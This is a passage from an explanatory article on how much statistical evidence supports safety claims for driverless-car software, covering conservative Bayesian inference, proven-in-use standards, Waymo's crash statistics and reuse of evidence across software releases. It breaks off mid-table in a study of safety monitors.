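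#### What the missing detail costs

Salako and Muhammad measured the effect with conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which uses only the prior beliefs an assessor can defend and gives the lowest confidence consistent with them. Their target was far more demanding than the sample log could support. Their assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor fails at most about once in nine billion decisions, and wants 95% confidence in an upper limit on its failure rate.

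As long as the monitor never fails, there are no failures to classify, so both kinds of log lead to the same answer despite the missing detail.

The coarse log and the log that records the type of failure lead to different results after one failure. Suppose the monitor has made about 900 billion correct decisions, enough for 95% confidence in some limit, and then fails once. To regain that confidence, the assessor needs roughly 10 billion further correct decisions with the coarse log, but about 10 trillion if the type of failure is recorded. A thousand cars driving without a break, each making ten decisions a second, would take 12 days to reach the smaller number and 32 years to reach the larger.

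The thousandfold gap comes from one set of illustrative numbers and is a worst case. It also assumes that the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of failure. If the assessor can justify only a minimum total rate, a single failure of known type reduces their confidence to zero, and no amount of later success restores it.

To see why, let $p$ be the probability of a false alarm and $q$ the probability of a miss. The probability of one particular sequence with a single false alarm in $n$ decisions is

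$$p\,(1-p-q)^{n-1}$$

If the log says only that one failure occurred, the corresponding expression is

$$(p+q)\,(1-p-q)^{n-1}$$

Suppose the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor's failures are all misses, so that $p=0$. Such a monitor could never have produced the false alarm, so the first expression is zero and the most sceptical assessor concludes that this monitor is not a good one. The coarse log omits this evidence against the monitor. It records only "one failure", which a good monitor could have produced by missing something, so the second expression stays above zero.

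CBI's conservatism thus covers every prior belief that the assessor has not ruled out, but not information missing from the log. When the failure types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest value. For two failures, the combinations are two false alarms, two misses, or one of each.

This is safe, but the lowest answer may still be zero. To avoid that, the assessor needs evidence that even good monitors sometimes make each kind of mistake. Better logging alone does not provide this evidence, but earlier tests of comparable monitors might.

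The calculation assumes the labels are correct, although every label on an intervention depends on a simulation. It also adds false alarms and misses together as if they were equally harmful, and it applies only between significant software updates.

### Preparing a new function

Shadow mode reduces the need for simulation. If a monitor running in shadow mode calls for an intervention, the car carries on with its plan. The recording then shows whether that plan was safe, unless a human driver intervened.

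New steering or braking software is harder to judge this way. Once the software would have steered or braked differently from the driver, the recording no longer shows what the vehicle would have encountered next. A disagreement is also not necessarily the software's error, since the driver may have been wrong.

Tesla was the first company to explicitly propose shadow mode for mass-produced cars, according to *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023). Tesla told California's vehicle regulator, in a letter that Automotive Testing Technology International quoted in 2018, that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were running new features in the background. Tesla compared the features' decisions with those of its existing driver assistance system and with what drivers did. Over the same reporting year, it tested no cars in autonomous mode on California's public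 roads.

The letter presents this data mainly as a help in developing the software, and the 2023 survey likewise describes shadow mode as a way to select useful data. Selection is fine for training, but it can make the data unusable for estimating a rate. If cars send back only the moments when the software and the driver disagreed, engineers receive difficult cases but no measure of exposure. The cars also need to report the total number of decisions the software made and the conditions under which it made them.

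Before seeking European approval for FSD, Tesla also used supervised driving. Its trained staff covered nearly a million miles in Europe with FSD engaged and drove about two million manually to collect training data. Between June and November 2025, FSD repeatedly drove fixed routes through six cities. Tesla scored more than 230,000 interactions with features such as crossings and roundabouts, and counted an interaction as a failure if the safety driver had to intervene.

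Tesla reports no safety-critical events on these routes and a 98.9% pass rate in 6,974 roundabout tests. That pass rate implies about 77 interventions at roundabouts, but it doesn't show how many would have been collisions if nobody had intervened. Waymo uses simulations to try to estimate that number. An advantage of fixed routes is that engineers can repeat them with the next release and compare the two releases on the same roads, though other conditions may differ.

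Tesla also turns events from customers' cars into track tests. Teslarati's *Tesla highlights FSD safety edge case test videos* quotes Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, describing these tests as one of more than ten validation methods. Waymo similarly adds rare situations it discovers to its closed-course tests, according to *Industry Best Practices in Robotics Software Engineering* (2022).

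When Waymo enters a new area, it begins with manual driving, then lets the software drive with a trained operator on board, and removes the operator only after a separate review. Webb and colleagues consider the supervised stage highly credible evidence because the software under evaluation is driving nearly all of the time. Simulation has to fill in only the moments after a takeover. Replay covers far more miles, and Waymo was already simulating millions of miles a day in 2020, but it relies on the simulator throughout. A company that updates its software every few weeks will have many more replayed miles than real ones for each release.

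## Calculating what failure-free operation shows about an unchanged system

It is easiest to calculate how much evidence a release's real miles provide if the same software meets the same mix of conditions throughout. Suppose also that every demand has the same probability of failure, $p$, regardless of what happened on earlier demands. Real driving violates this second assumption, so a failure-free record can be weaker evidence than it looks. The calculation therefore gives the manufacturer's best case.

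### The 3/n rule

A system with failure probability $p$ gets through $n$ demands without failing with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

The larger $p$ is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean run of this length would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a truck has handled 10,000 demands without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3 failures per 10,000 demands. The bound rises to 4.6 at 99% confidence and falls to 1.2 at 70%.

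The calculation shows only that a worse truck would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. It doesn't follow that the truck has a 95% chance of being at least this good. To work out that chance, an assessor also has to say how likely the truck was to be this good before its record was known. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that these two kinds of confidence have "radically different meanings", although people base decisions on both.

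### 275 million miles

The best-known use of this calculation comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, treat each mile as a demand and each death as a failure. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

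without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. Over that distance, human drivers would be expected to cause three deaths.

A death during the test raises the required distance. The company must now drive far enough that a car with the human death rate would have had only a 5% chance of *one death or none*. Kalra and Paddock's general formula puts that distance at about 435 million miles. It rises to 578 million miles with two deaths and 711 million with three.

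These larger figures apply only if the software stays the same after the crash. A manufacturer would normally look for a fault and fix it, and the miles driven before the fix would then belong to an earlier release.

Estimating the death rate takes even longer than showing that it is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a company would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate a rate near that of human drivers to within 20%, which would take 8.8 billion miles.

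### What one release can show

Suppose a company runs 3,000 driverless cars, each covering 100 miles a day, and issues a new release every six weeks. Each release then drives

$$3{,}000 \times 100 \times 42 = 12.6 \text{ million miles}$$

If nobody dies, the upper bound is about 24 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 22 times the human rate. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have an 87% chance of completing the six weeks without a death, and even a fleet five times as dangerous would have a 50% chance.

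To reach 275 million miles on one release, the company would need about 65,000 cars or would have to leave the software unchanged for two and a half years.

Some critics think Kalra and Paddock chose an unfairly small fleet, and one asked in a December 2025 mailing-list discussion why they had assumed only 100 vehicles. According to a calculation in the same discussion, 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years instead of 400. But that fleet would drive only about 72 million miles in six weeks, enough to bound the death rate at nearly four times the human rate. Tesla's customers cover distances like these much faster with Full Self-Driving, but they supervise the system as it drives.

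In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to that discussion, Strigini (2025) defends the RAND conclusion. He agrees that it is normally wrong to assume an unchanging car in an unchanging world, but he thinks it is useful to check whether a safety claim would hold even under the best possible conditions. He says that companies still claim great levels of safety on far too little evidence, and that this check exposes such claims.

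More frequent events are much easier to measure. US drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, or about 10 in the distance that the invented fleet covers on one release. If the fleet had four or fewer, the company could claim with 95% confidence that this release injures people less often than human drivers do, provided that both counts use the same definition of an injury. So six weeks can be enough to support a claim about injuries, but not one about deaths.

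### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

Engineers in other industries faced this problem long before driverless cars. For some critical equipment on airliners, the target was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what could convince anyone that software had met such a target.

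They used Bayesian inference, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. Suppose the observer knows nothing at first and spreads their belief evenly over all possible rates. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, this probability is one half, so the observer can give even odds that the software will run without failure for as long again as it already has. To give even odds of a billion more failure-free hours, the observer must already have seen a billion, which would take a single copy 114,000 years.

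An observer with a strong prior belief needs less testing, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but is willing to test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

Littlewood and Strigini considered whether other evidence could fill the gap. One candidate was mathematical proof, but a proof applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. They also considered fixing each fault as it appears. In their example, a military-style command and control system, testers needed nearly 12 times as much running time to make the average time between failures 3.7 times longer. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, and the faults that remain rarely cause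 failures and are hard to find.

Another possibility is a long series of small improvements, each left in service until it has built up a convincing record. Of their cases, this is the closest to a modern car maker's updates. They accept the idea for some simple hardware, but for large software systems there is evidence that fixes eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. There is also no limit to the damage a bad fix can do, and they see no way to gain high confidence in a fix except by running the software for a long time afterwards.

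Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not nearly enough in their view. They concluded that even if engineers built such reliable software, nobody would know it was that reliable until it had been in use for a very long time.

Littlewood and Strigini are sometimes credited with setting a fixed limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They deny this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and say that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence that can be collected about it. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so the main doubt had moved from the number of tests to whether the test equipment was trustworthy.

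### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers know something about a driverless car before they put it on the road, and it seems wasteful to leave that knowledge out of the calculation. Turning it into a prior is difficult because ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete one, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Assessors often pick a convenient mathematical curve, which adds assumptions that they cannot justify. When the test has produced no failures, the answer may depend heavily on those assumptions. Strigini writes in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* that in such cases "the engineers are asked to pretend they know more than they do".

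Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) needs only a partial statement of prior belief, such as "I am 80% confident that the system fails at most once in 10,000 demands". CBI then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the lowest confidence in the claim. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) worked on an early version of the idea in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*.

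Let $\theta$ be the assessor's confidence that the failure probability is at most $\varepsilon$, a target that the developers were aiming for. The company wants to claim that the failure probability is at most $p$, which is less demanding than $\varepsilon$. To find the worst prior, imagine a sceptic who accepts the assessor's statement but arranges everything else to hurt the claim:

- The sceptic puts all of the $\theta$ at exactly $\varepsilon$. Of all the systems that meet the target, these are the least likely to pass a long test.
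- The sceptic puts the remaining $1-\theta$ just above $p$. These systems break the claim, but only barely, so they are the bad systems most likely to pass.

After $n$ demands without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives this confidence in the bound $p$:

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

If $\theta = 0.8$, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $p = 0.001$, then under the sceptic's prior, 800 of every 1,000 systems are good and fail once in 10,000 demands, while 200 are bad and fail just over once in 1,000. After 1,730 demands each, about 673 of the good systems and 35 of the bad ones will have had no failures. Of these 708 systems, 95% are good, so we can be 95% confident that a system with this record is good.

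The classical calculation, which uses no prior, would require 2,995 clean demands. CBI does not always need fewer, however:

| Prior confidence $\theta$ | Clean demands needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

Below a prior confidence of about 56%, CBI requires more testing than the classical method. In the last row, the assessor was already 95% confident that the system met a stricter target, so they did not need the test to support this claim. The claim then depends on whether that confidence was justified.

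CBI never supports a claim stricter than $\varepsilon$, however long the clean record, because the sceptic can always put every good system at exactly $\varepsilon$. The worst prior also depends on what the company wants to claim. An assessor who uses the worst prior for one claim to support another, such as a claim about the expected failure rate, can be too optimistic. For this reason, Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe CBI's conservatism as "relative, not absolute".

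#### Applied to driverless cars

Zhao and colleagues repeat the RAND calculation with CBI. They imagine a company that aims for a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers and wants to claim a rate no higher than the human one. RAND's calculation required 275 million miles without a death. With CBI, the company needs 69 million if it has 90% prior confidence that it has met its target, and 476 million if it has only 10%.

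The fleet of 3,000 cars would need more than five releases to drive even 69 million miles. If the company starts with 90% confidence, six weeks without a death raise it to just 91%. To reach 95% by the end of the six weeks, the company would have to start at 94%. Almost all of the confidence has to come from work done before the release goes on the road.

A death raises the required mileage much more under CBI than in the classical calculation. In Zhao and colleagues' model, one death raises it from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, because they let the sceptic suppose that a good car might kill someone only once in $10^{15}$ miles. Such a car would almost never have had the accident, so the death is strong evidence of a bad car. If the assessor could use data on unavoidable accidents, such as those caused by burst tyres, to show that even the best possible car would kill someone at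 least once in $10^{11}$ miles, the requirement would fall to about 710 million.

Strigini suggests the more modest question of whether the cars will get through the next stretch of driving without a serious accident. If an assessor has 90% prior confidence that such accidents are extremely rare, a clean record supports about 94% confidence that there will be none over a further distance five times as long. With no prior belief, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives only a one-in-six chance of no serious accident over that distance. Here too the prior matters far more than the record. The invented company would also replace its release long before the cars had driven that far.

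### Where prior confidence can come from

Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation and, above all, simple safety subsystems, such as a monitor that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers may be able to verify such a monitor by conventional methods, especially if it does not use machine learning. To estimate $\theta$, they would take the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later turned out to be free of dangerous faults, and lower it somewhat to allow for doubts about the data.

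Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper has a formula for this kind of track record. If a development method has succeeded on all $n$ of its previous projects, and the assessor had no earlier opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds on the next one is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

Three successes out of three justify a $\theta$ of 80%, and eight out of eight justify 90%. Both figures hold only if the new project resembles the old ones, but Littlewood and Strigini say that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

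Using a track record as evidence also requires knowing that the earlier projects succeeded. For a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, the 3/n rule requires about 30,000 failure-free demands from each earlier system, which is feasible for many products. For a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, it requires 27 billion miles without a death from each. A track record can therefore support the 80% prior confidence in the modest example, but it cannot yet support the 90% in the driverless-car example. The 90% would have to rest on the monitor, its verification, and the argument that it catches errors in the rest of the software.

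The record in other industries is not much better. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting evidence on how often properties engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. They were astonished that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what following its recommended practices showed about a system's reliability.

### Proven in use

The safety standards ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 both allow the argument that a component is "proven in use", meaning that its service record shows it is reliable enough even though its makers did not develop it according to the standard. The required hours of service come from the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule.

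ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from ASIL A, the least demanding, to ASIL D. Schlummer (2012), a German doctoral thesis on proven-in-use arguments in the car industry, sets out the limits in the standard's 2010 draft, which use a confidence level of only 70%. The 2018 edition kept that level, according to *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a blog post by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices. IEC 61508 grades requirements from SIL 1 to SIL 4 and gives the operating hours needed for 95% and 99% confidence.

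| Level | Failure rate to show, per hour | Confidence | Hours without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL A | $10^{-7}$ | 70% | 12 million |
| ASIL B and C | $10^{-8}$ | 70% | 120 million |
| ASIL D | $10^{-9}$ | 70% | 1.2 billion |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-7}$ | 95% | 30 million |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-7}$ | 99% | 46 million |

Published figures for the failure-free hours needed to support SIL 2 under IEC 61508 differ by a factor of ten, because SIL 2 covers failure rates from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ per hour and sources use different ends of that range. Analog Devices uses $10^{-7}$ and reports that its result matches the standard's own table. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, uses $10^{-6}$ and gets 3 million hours for 95% confidence.

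ISO 26262 defines a failure as an incident that the manufacturer can observe, that the component caused and that could have violated a safety goal. One such incident roughly doubles the required hours. A manufacturer with no incidents so far may claim provisional credit at a failure rate three times higher, which cuts the ASIL D requirement to 400 million hours. Schlummer notes that the standard gives no reason for the factor of three.

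These rules suit parts that go into very large numbers of cars. If a million cars share the same control unit and each runs for 400 hours a year, they reach the ASIL D figure in three years. The fleet of 3,000 driverless cars, averaging 25 mph, would take 274 years. It would reach the ASIL A figure in under three years, but only if the company stopped updating the software. The standard also requires each unit in the sample to be observed for at least a year, so a release that lasts six weeks can't qualify.

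#### Conditions that the hours do not cover

Besides enough hours, the calculation requires that somebody detected every failure and that future inputs will have exactly the same distribution as past ones. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) reports that many developers want to put in their numbers and conclude that their software is good enough for some SIL, but that this generally does not work because of these two requirements.

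They mean "exactly" literally. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. Suppose that combination never occurred in the old application but occasionally occurs in the new one, and the inputs are otherwise identical. The software will now fail regularly, even if it ran for 100 million hours without a failure in the old application.

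Field records can also overstate operating hours and miss failures. Analog Devices points out that some shipped units may be in storage as spares, and that users put up with software glitches without reporting them. Schlummer objects to assuming a constant failure rate, because complex electronics often fail more when they are new.

#### How much may change

IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis of any difference between the old and new operating environments. ISO 26262 requires the manufacturer to analyse changes to the component as well as to its surroundings. Schlummer lists software corrections, added functions and new development tools among the changes to analyse. The manufacturer must also analyse new calibration data if they affect the component's behaviour in a way that could violate a safety goal. It may disregard a change only after showing that the change definitely has no effect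 on the safety of the whole system.

A company could perhaps show this for a corrected spelling mistake on a display, but it would struggle to do so for a retrained pedestrian detector. An unchanged brake controller is a better candidate for proven-in-use credit, but an update to any component that interacts with it counts as a change in its surroundings. If new driving software brakes harder or more often than the old, the company has to show that the controller's service record still applies.

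## Carrying evidence from the old release over to the new one

Proven-in-use rules give a company little credit for software it has just changed, but the company still has the old release's record, which is usually much longer than the new one's. It can discard that record, pool it with the new one, or give it limited weight. Take a truck whose old software handled 10,000 demands without a failure and whose new software has handled 500. At 95% confidence, the 3/n rule gives very different upper bounds on the new software's failure rate:

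| Treatment of the old record | Demands counted | Upper bound, failures per 10,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| Discard it | 500 | 60 |
| Count each old demand as a tenth of a new one | 1,500 | 20 |
| Pool it | 10,500 | 2.9 |

The weight of one tenth is invented, and a company that chose it because it seemed reasonable could not explain why it was better than one hundredth.

Discarding the old release's record is not always the cautious choice. If the old software had failed five times, starting again from zero would erase those failures too.

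### Waymo's pooled crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It finds 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury (841 fewer), 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed (357 fewer), and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death (55 fewer). These figures combine all the software releases used over those miles.

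To make the comparison fair, Waymo uses human crash data from the counties where it operates, gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and leaves out freeways. It also raises the human injury figures, because about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million Waymo miles.

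This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars, over their whole history, have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. It is much weaker evidence about the software they were running at the end of June. In the second quarter of 2026 the cars drove about 51 million miles, or 23 million every six weeks. Imagine that Waymo had put a new release on all its cars in the middle of May, and that every earlier release had matched the overall injury-crash rate. The pooled figure would barely react to a bad release:

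| Injury-crash rate of the imagined release | Pooled reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Same as earlier releases | 82% |
| Twice as high | 81% |
| As high as human drivers' | 75% |

Splitting the data by release would reveal the worst of these cases at once, because the cars would have had about 88 injury crashes in six weeks instead of 16. But a fault that affected only one kind of crash could still go unnoticed. Waymo's cars have had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian in 271 million miles, or about 0.6 every six weeks. A release that tripled this rate would add only about one crash before the next release replaced it.

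#### The latest quarter

Subtracting Waymo's earlier totals from its latest ones isolates the most recent miles. In June, Waymo (2026) published an update covering 220 million miles, up to the end of March, and reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had. That percentage and Waymo's figure of 47 fewer such crashes imply that its cars had had three. The figures for the end of June also imply three, so Waymo recorded no new ones in the second quarter, when human drivers would have had about eight.

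If one release had driven all those miles, this would be good evidence that it seriously injured people less often than human drivers do. But a release may not start and end with the quarter, and Waymo may run several releases at once. The newest quarter's data are also the most likely to be incomplete, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious from the police report and marks it "unknown" if the report has not arrived by publication.

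Waymo says it pools its miles because splitting them would weaken the statistics, and because studies of older safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, often combine data from several manufacturers. These are good reasons if the question is whether the technology has reduced crashes. Waymo assesses the safety of a new release separately, in its review before release. It also says it has not driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes on their own.

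### Giving the old record limited weight

Insurers often have to price a risk that has little data of its own. One of their methods, credibility weighting, mixes the new record with an older or broader one:

$$\text{estimate} = Z \times \text{new rate} + (1-Z) \times \text{old rate}$$

The weight $Z$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows as new data arrive. For example, if the old release had 0.7 injury crashes per million miles and the new one has had 1.2 so far, a $Z$ of 0.3 gives an estimate of 0.85.

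*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies this method to driverless cars. Its data include 648 Waymo crashes between June 2025 and April 2026, involving three software versions. The crash reports name the version, but Waymo publishes mileage by city rather than by version, so the paper had to estimate mileage from the company's cumulative totals.

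Such estimates can be badly wrong. The paper divides the miles among cities by their share of Waymo's mileage up to December 2025, which gives Austin 7.3 million miles for the whole period. Waymo's totals imply that its cars drove about 5 million miles in Austin between January and March 2026 alone. The true figure is therefore probably well above 7.3 million, which would make Austin's crash rate lower than the paper's data suggest, and no choice of $Z$ can correct that error.

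An insurer that chooses $Z$ badly loses money and can correct the premium next year. A safety case needs a conservative bound and a reason for the weight it gives to the old record.

### The no-worse-than model

Littlewood and colleagues proposed a way to derive that weight from beliefs that an assessor can defend, and Salako and colleagues generalised it a year later. The model treats the failure probabilities of both releases as unknown. Call them $x_{\text{old}}$ and $x_{\text{new}}$. The assessor makes three statements about them, here with illustrative numbers:

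- I am 80% confident that the old release fails at most once in 10,000 demands.
- I am 80% confident that the new release does too.
- I am 90% confident that the new release is no worse than the old one, so that $x_{\text{new}} \le x_{\text{old}}$.

The third is the no-worse-than claim, with confidence level $\phi$. It lets us use the old release's record as evidence about the new release. If the old release has run well for a long time, $x_{\text{old}}$ is probably small, and if the new release is no worse, $x_{\text{new}}$ is small too.

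To do the calculation, imagine every possible pair of values for the two releases. After $n_{\text{old}}$ clean demands on the old release and $n_{\text{new}}$ on the new one, Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each pair by

$$(1-x_{\text{old}})^{n_{\text{old}}}\,(1-x_{\text{new}})^{n_{\text{new}}}$$

The confidence that the new release meets its target is the share of the remaining probability on pairs in which it does. As with a single system, conservative Bayesian inference uses the worst prior that fits the assessor's statements.

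#### How a good old record can lower confidence

One would expect every clean demand on the old release to help the new one. Salako and colleagues found that it need not. The reason becomes clear if we let a sceptic arrange 1,000 imaginary pairs of releases so that they fit all three statements:

| Pairs | The old release fails | The new release fails |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | once in 10,000 demands | once in 10,000 demands |
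| 100 | every time | once in 10,000 demands |
| 100 | just over once in 1,000 | just over once in 1,000 |
| 100 | never | just over once in 1,000 |

The old release is good in 800 pairs, the new one is good in 800, and the new one is no worse in 900. Now suppose the company wants to claim that the new release fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and has not yet tested it. Its confidence depends on the old record like this:

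| Clean demands on the old release | Confidence in the new release |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 78% |
| 2,200 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 72% |
| 20,000 | 49% |

The first clean demand rules out the 100 pairs in which the old release always fails. The new release was good in all of them, so confidence in it drops. Confidence then rises as more clean demands rule out the pairs in which both releases are mediocre. Later it falls again, because the old release in each good pair fails about once in 10,000 demands, so a long clean record rules out most of those pairs too. After 20,000 clean demands, only about 95 of the 700 good pairs would remain, along with all 100 pairs in which a perfect old release was followed by a poor new one. With an even longer record, confidence falls towards zero.

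These percentages come from one arrangement, and another might give lower percentages. They are therefore upper bounds on the confidence that the model can guarantee.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, describe such effects as "paradoxical" but correct. In their example from the earlier work, confidence falls at first and recovers only after 10 million clean demands on the old system. It peaks at about 500 million demands and then declines.

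The effect could plausibly occur in engineering too. A company might replace one supplier's brake controller with another's, knowing that the second supplier's controllers are at least as safe as the first's in nine comparisons out of ten. If the outgoing controller turns out to be the best the first supplier ever made, the chance that its replacement is at least as safe is less than nine in ten. The no-worse-than claim was true of a typical pair, and the outgoing controller's long clean record has shown that this pair is not typical.

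### Unconditional improvement

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues remove the paradox by asking for a stronger belief, which they call unconditional improvement. The assessor must be able to say that the new release is no worse with confidence $\phi$, whatever the true failure probability of the old one:

$$P(x_{\text{new}} \le x_{\text{old}} \mid x_{\text{old}}) = \phi \quad \text{for every value of } x_{\text{old}}$$

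The sceptic's arrangement breaks this rule. Of the 100 pairs with a perfect old release, 90 would now need a perfect new one too.

The stronger belief is most clearly justified when an update adds an independent safety monitor and changes nothing else. If the monitor can only prevent failures, the new system fails only on demands where the old one would have failed too. This reasoning applies however reliable the old system was. It can still be wrong, because the engineers may have made a mistake in the design or the analysis. An assessor would base $\phi$ on how often changes that engineers had "verified to be safer" turned out to do harm.

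Under unconditional improvement, more clean operation of the old release always helps, but only up to a limit. As the old record grows without end, the guaranteed confidence that the new release's failure probability is at most $p$ approaches

$$\frac{\phi(1-\varepsilon)^{n_{\text{new}}}}{\phi(1-\varepsilon)^{n_{\text{new}}} + (1-\phi)(1-p)^{n_{\text{new}}}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the stricter level in the assessor's first two statements. This is the formula for a single system with $\phi$ in place of $\theta$, the prior confidence that the system meets the stricter level. So the most that an old record can do is to raise the assessor's starting confidence in the new release from $\theta$ to $\phi$.

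With $\phi = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, $p = 0.001$ and an unlimited clean history for the old release, the new release needs about 830 clean demands for 95% confidence. Without that history, an assessor who was 80% confident at the start would need 1,730, or about 900 more.

#### Limits of the method

The 2022 paper leaves finite records to later work. They can guarantee much less confidence than an unlimited record. With $\theta = 0.8$ and $\phi = 0.9$, one prior that satisfies all the conditions gives only 85% confidence after 1,000 clean demands on the old release and none on the new one, and almost 90% after 5,000. The guaranteed confidence in each case can't be higher than the figure for this prior.

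Carrying evidence over also looks much less useful for claims about road deaths. In Zhao and colleagues' driverless-car example, with $\phi = 0.9$, the new release must drive 69 million miles without a death, however many miles the old release drove without one. Waymo's fleet would need about four months to drive that far at its pace in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, a company that updates its software every six weeks would replace each release before it had driven the required miles.

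If the company is confident enough in the improvement, the formula requires no driving. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues point out that, in theory, a regulator who required 90% confidence would have to accept a release with $\phi = 0.9$ and no operational testing. The argument would then rest entirely on $\phi$ and the old release's record.

The model covers a single change, but a company that releases an update every six weeks makes about nine a year. If each update independently has a 90% chance of being no worse than the last, the chance that this holds for all nine is 39%. To be 90% confident about the whole year, the company would need almost 99% confidence in each update. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues leave series of changes to future work. They also note that some updates are meant to improve performance, such as by making the ride smoother or quicker, which gives no reason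 to expect better safety.

### The same software in a changed environment

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the no-worse-than model to a vehicle whose surroundings change while its software stays the same. In its example, a car has driven through autumn and winter in one city and is about to drive there in spring and summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, which the paper takes as support for 90% confidence that summer is no worse. It leaves software updates to future work.

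The paper uses the same beliefs as for the 1,000 imaginary pairs. After 200 clean summer scenarios, the assessor can be 84.4% confident with no winter record, or 89.9% confident with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. According to the paper, those 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

These figures do not survive a check. The paper omits its proof, but both percentages are supposed to be the lowest that any permitted prior can give, so one permitted prior with a lower result is enough to refute them. With no winter record, the single-system formula gives

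$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9999^{200}}{0.8 \times 0.9999^{200} + 0.2 \times 0.999^{200}} \approx 0.827$$

The sceptic's 1,000 pairs satisfy all the paper's conditions and give exactly this value. With 1,000 clean winter scenarios, the same pairs give 84.7%, not 89.9%, so an assessor who relied on the published numbers would be overconfident. The paper also describes confidence as levelling off as the winter record grows, but the 2022 paper showed that it eventually falls to zero under these conditions.

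The idea may still be sound. If the software is unchanged and fails more often in difficult scenarios, the car should be safer in a season with fewer of them, however safe it already is. That is close to unconditional improvement, which would support a stronger result than the paper's condition does. The company would have to show that summer brings no new difficulties, such as low sun or more cyclists.

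### When a better driver makes a worse vehicle

All of these methods depend on the company's reasons for believing that the new release is no worse than the old one. A natural reason is that the new driving software crashes less often in tests. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) found in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* that this evidence can be misleading when the vehicle also has a safety monitor.

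The researchers trained a neural network to drive a simulated car through a city and saved five versions of it at different stages of training. A separate monitor, which did not use machine learning, used a laser scanner to check for obstacles and could make the car brake. The researchers first ran each version without the monitor through 2,400 scenarios with varying numbers of vehicles and pedestrians, and recorded the runs. Then they replayed each run that had ended in a crash and switched on emergency braking two seconds before the impact to see whether the monitor could prevent it.

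The last controller drove better than the second one at every level of traffic, but the whole car crashed more often at every level. The difference was greatest with twice the usual number of vehicles:

| | Second controller | Last controller |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per 100 km, controller alone | 69 | 51 |
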